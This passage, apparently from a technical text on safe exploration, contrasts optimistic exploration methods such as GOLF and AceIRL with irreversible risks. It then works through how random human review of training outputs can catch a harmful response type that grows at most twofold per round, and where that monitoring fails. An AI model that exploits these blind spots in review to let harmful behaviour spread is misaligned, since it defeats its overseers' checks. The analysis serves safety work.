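AceIRL and GOLF both seek out actions whose results are uncertain, and both assume that the learner can start again after every episode. GOLF acts on the most favourable prediction consistent with its data, so it may try racing a train over a level crossing if no data rule out a high value for doing so. Such exploration is unsafe where a mistake can't be undone, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, or where it would harm other people, as in medicine.

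Collecting the missing data is impossible if the case does not exist yet, like traffic on an unopened bridge, or if the developer cannot bring it about, like a once-in-a-century flood. A simulator can supply examples of both, but the guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy in conditions where nobody can check it. Steier advises against deploying an improved policy when coverage is poor and new data are unavailable, and suggests reporting a range for the policy's value instead.

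A developer can widen coverage gradually, as a middle course between free exploration and none. Suppose each round of training can at most double the probability of any response, and people review 10,000 random responses after each round. A kind of harmful response that starts at one in a million can reach 0.1% of responses after ten rounds and more than half after 19. But because its share can at most double each round, it must fall between 0.03% and 0.06% after some round before it can exceed 0.06%, and that round's review has at least a 95% chance of including an example. This depends on reviewers recognising the harm and on the prompts staying the same. A few harmful responses will also occur before anyone notices the problem, which may be tolerable for rude replies but not for an action that could cause a disaster the first time.
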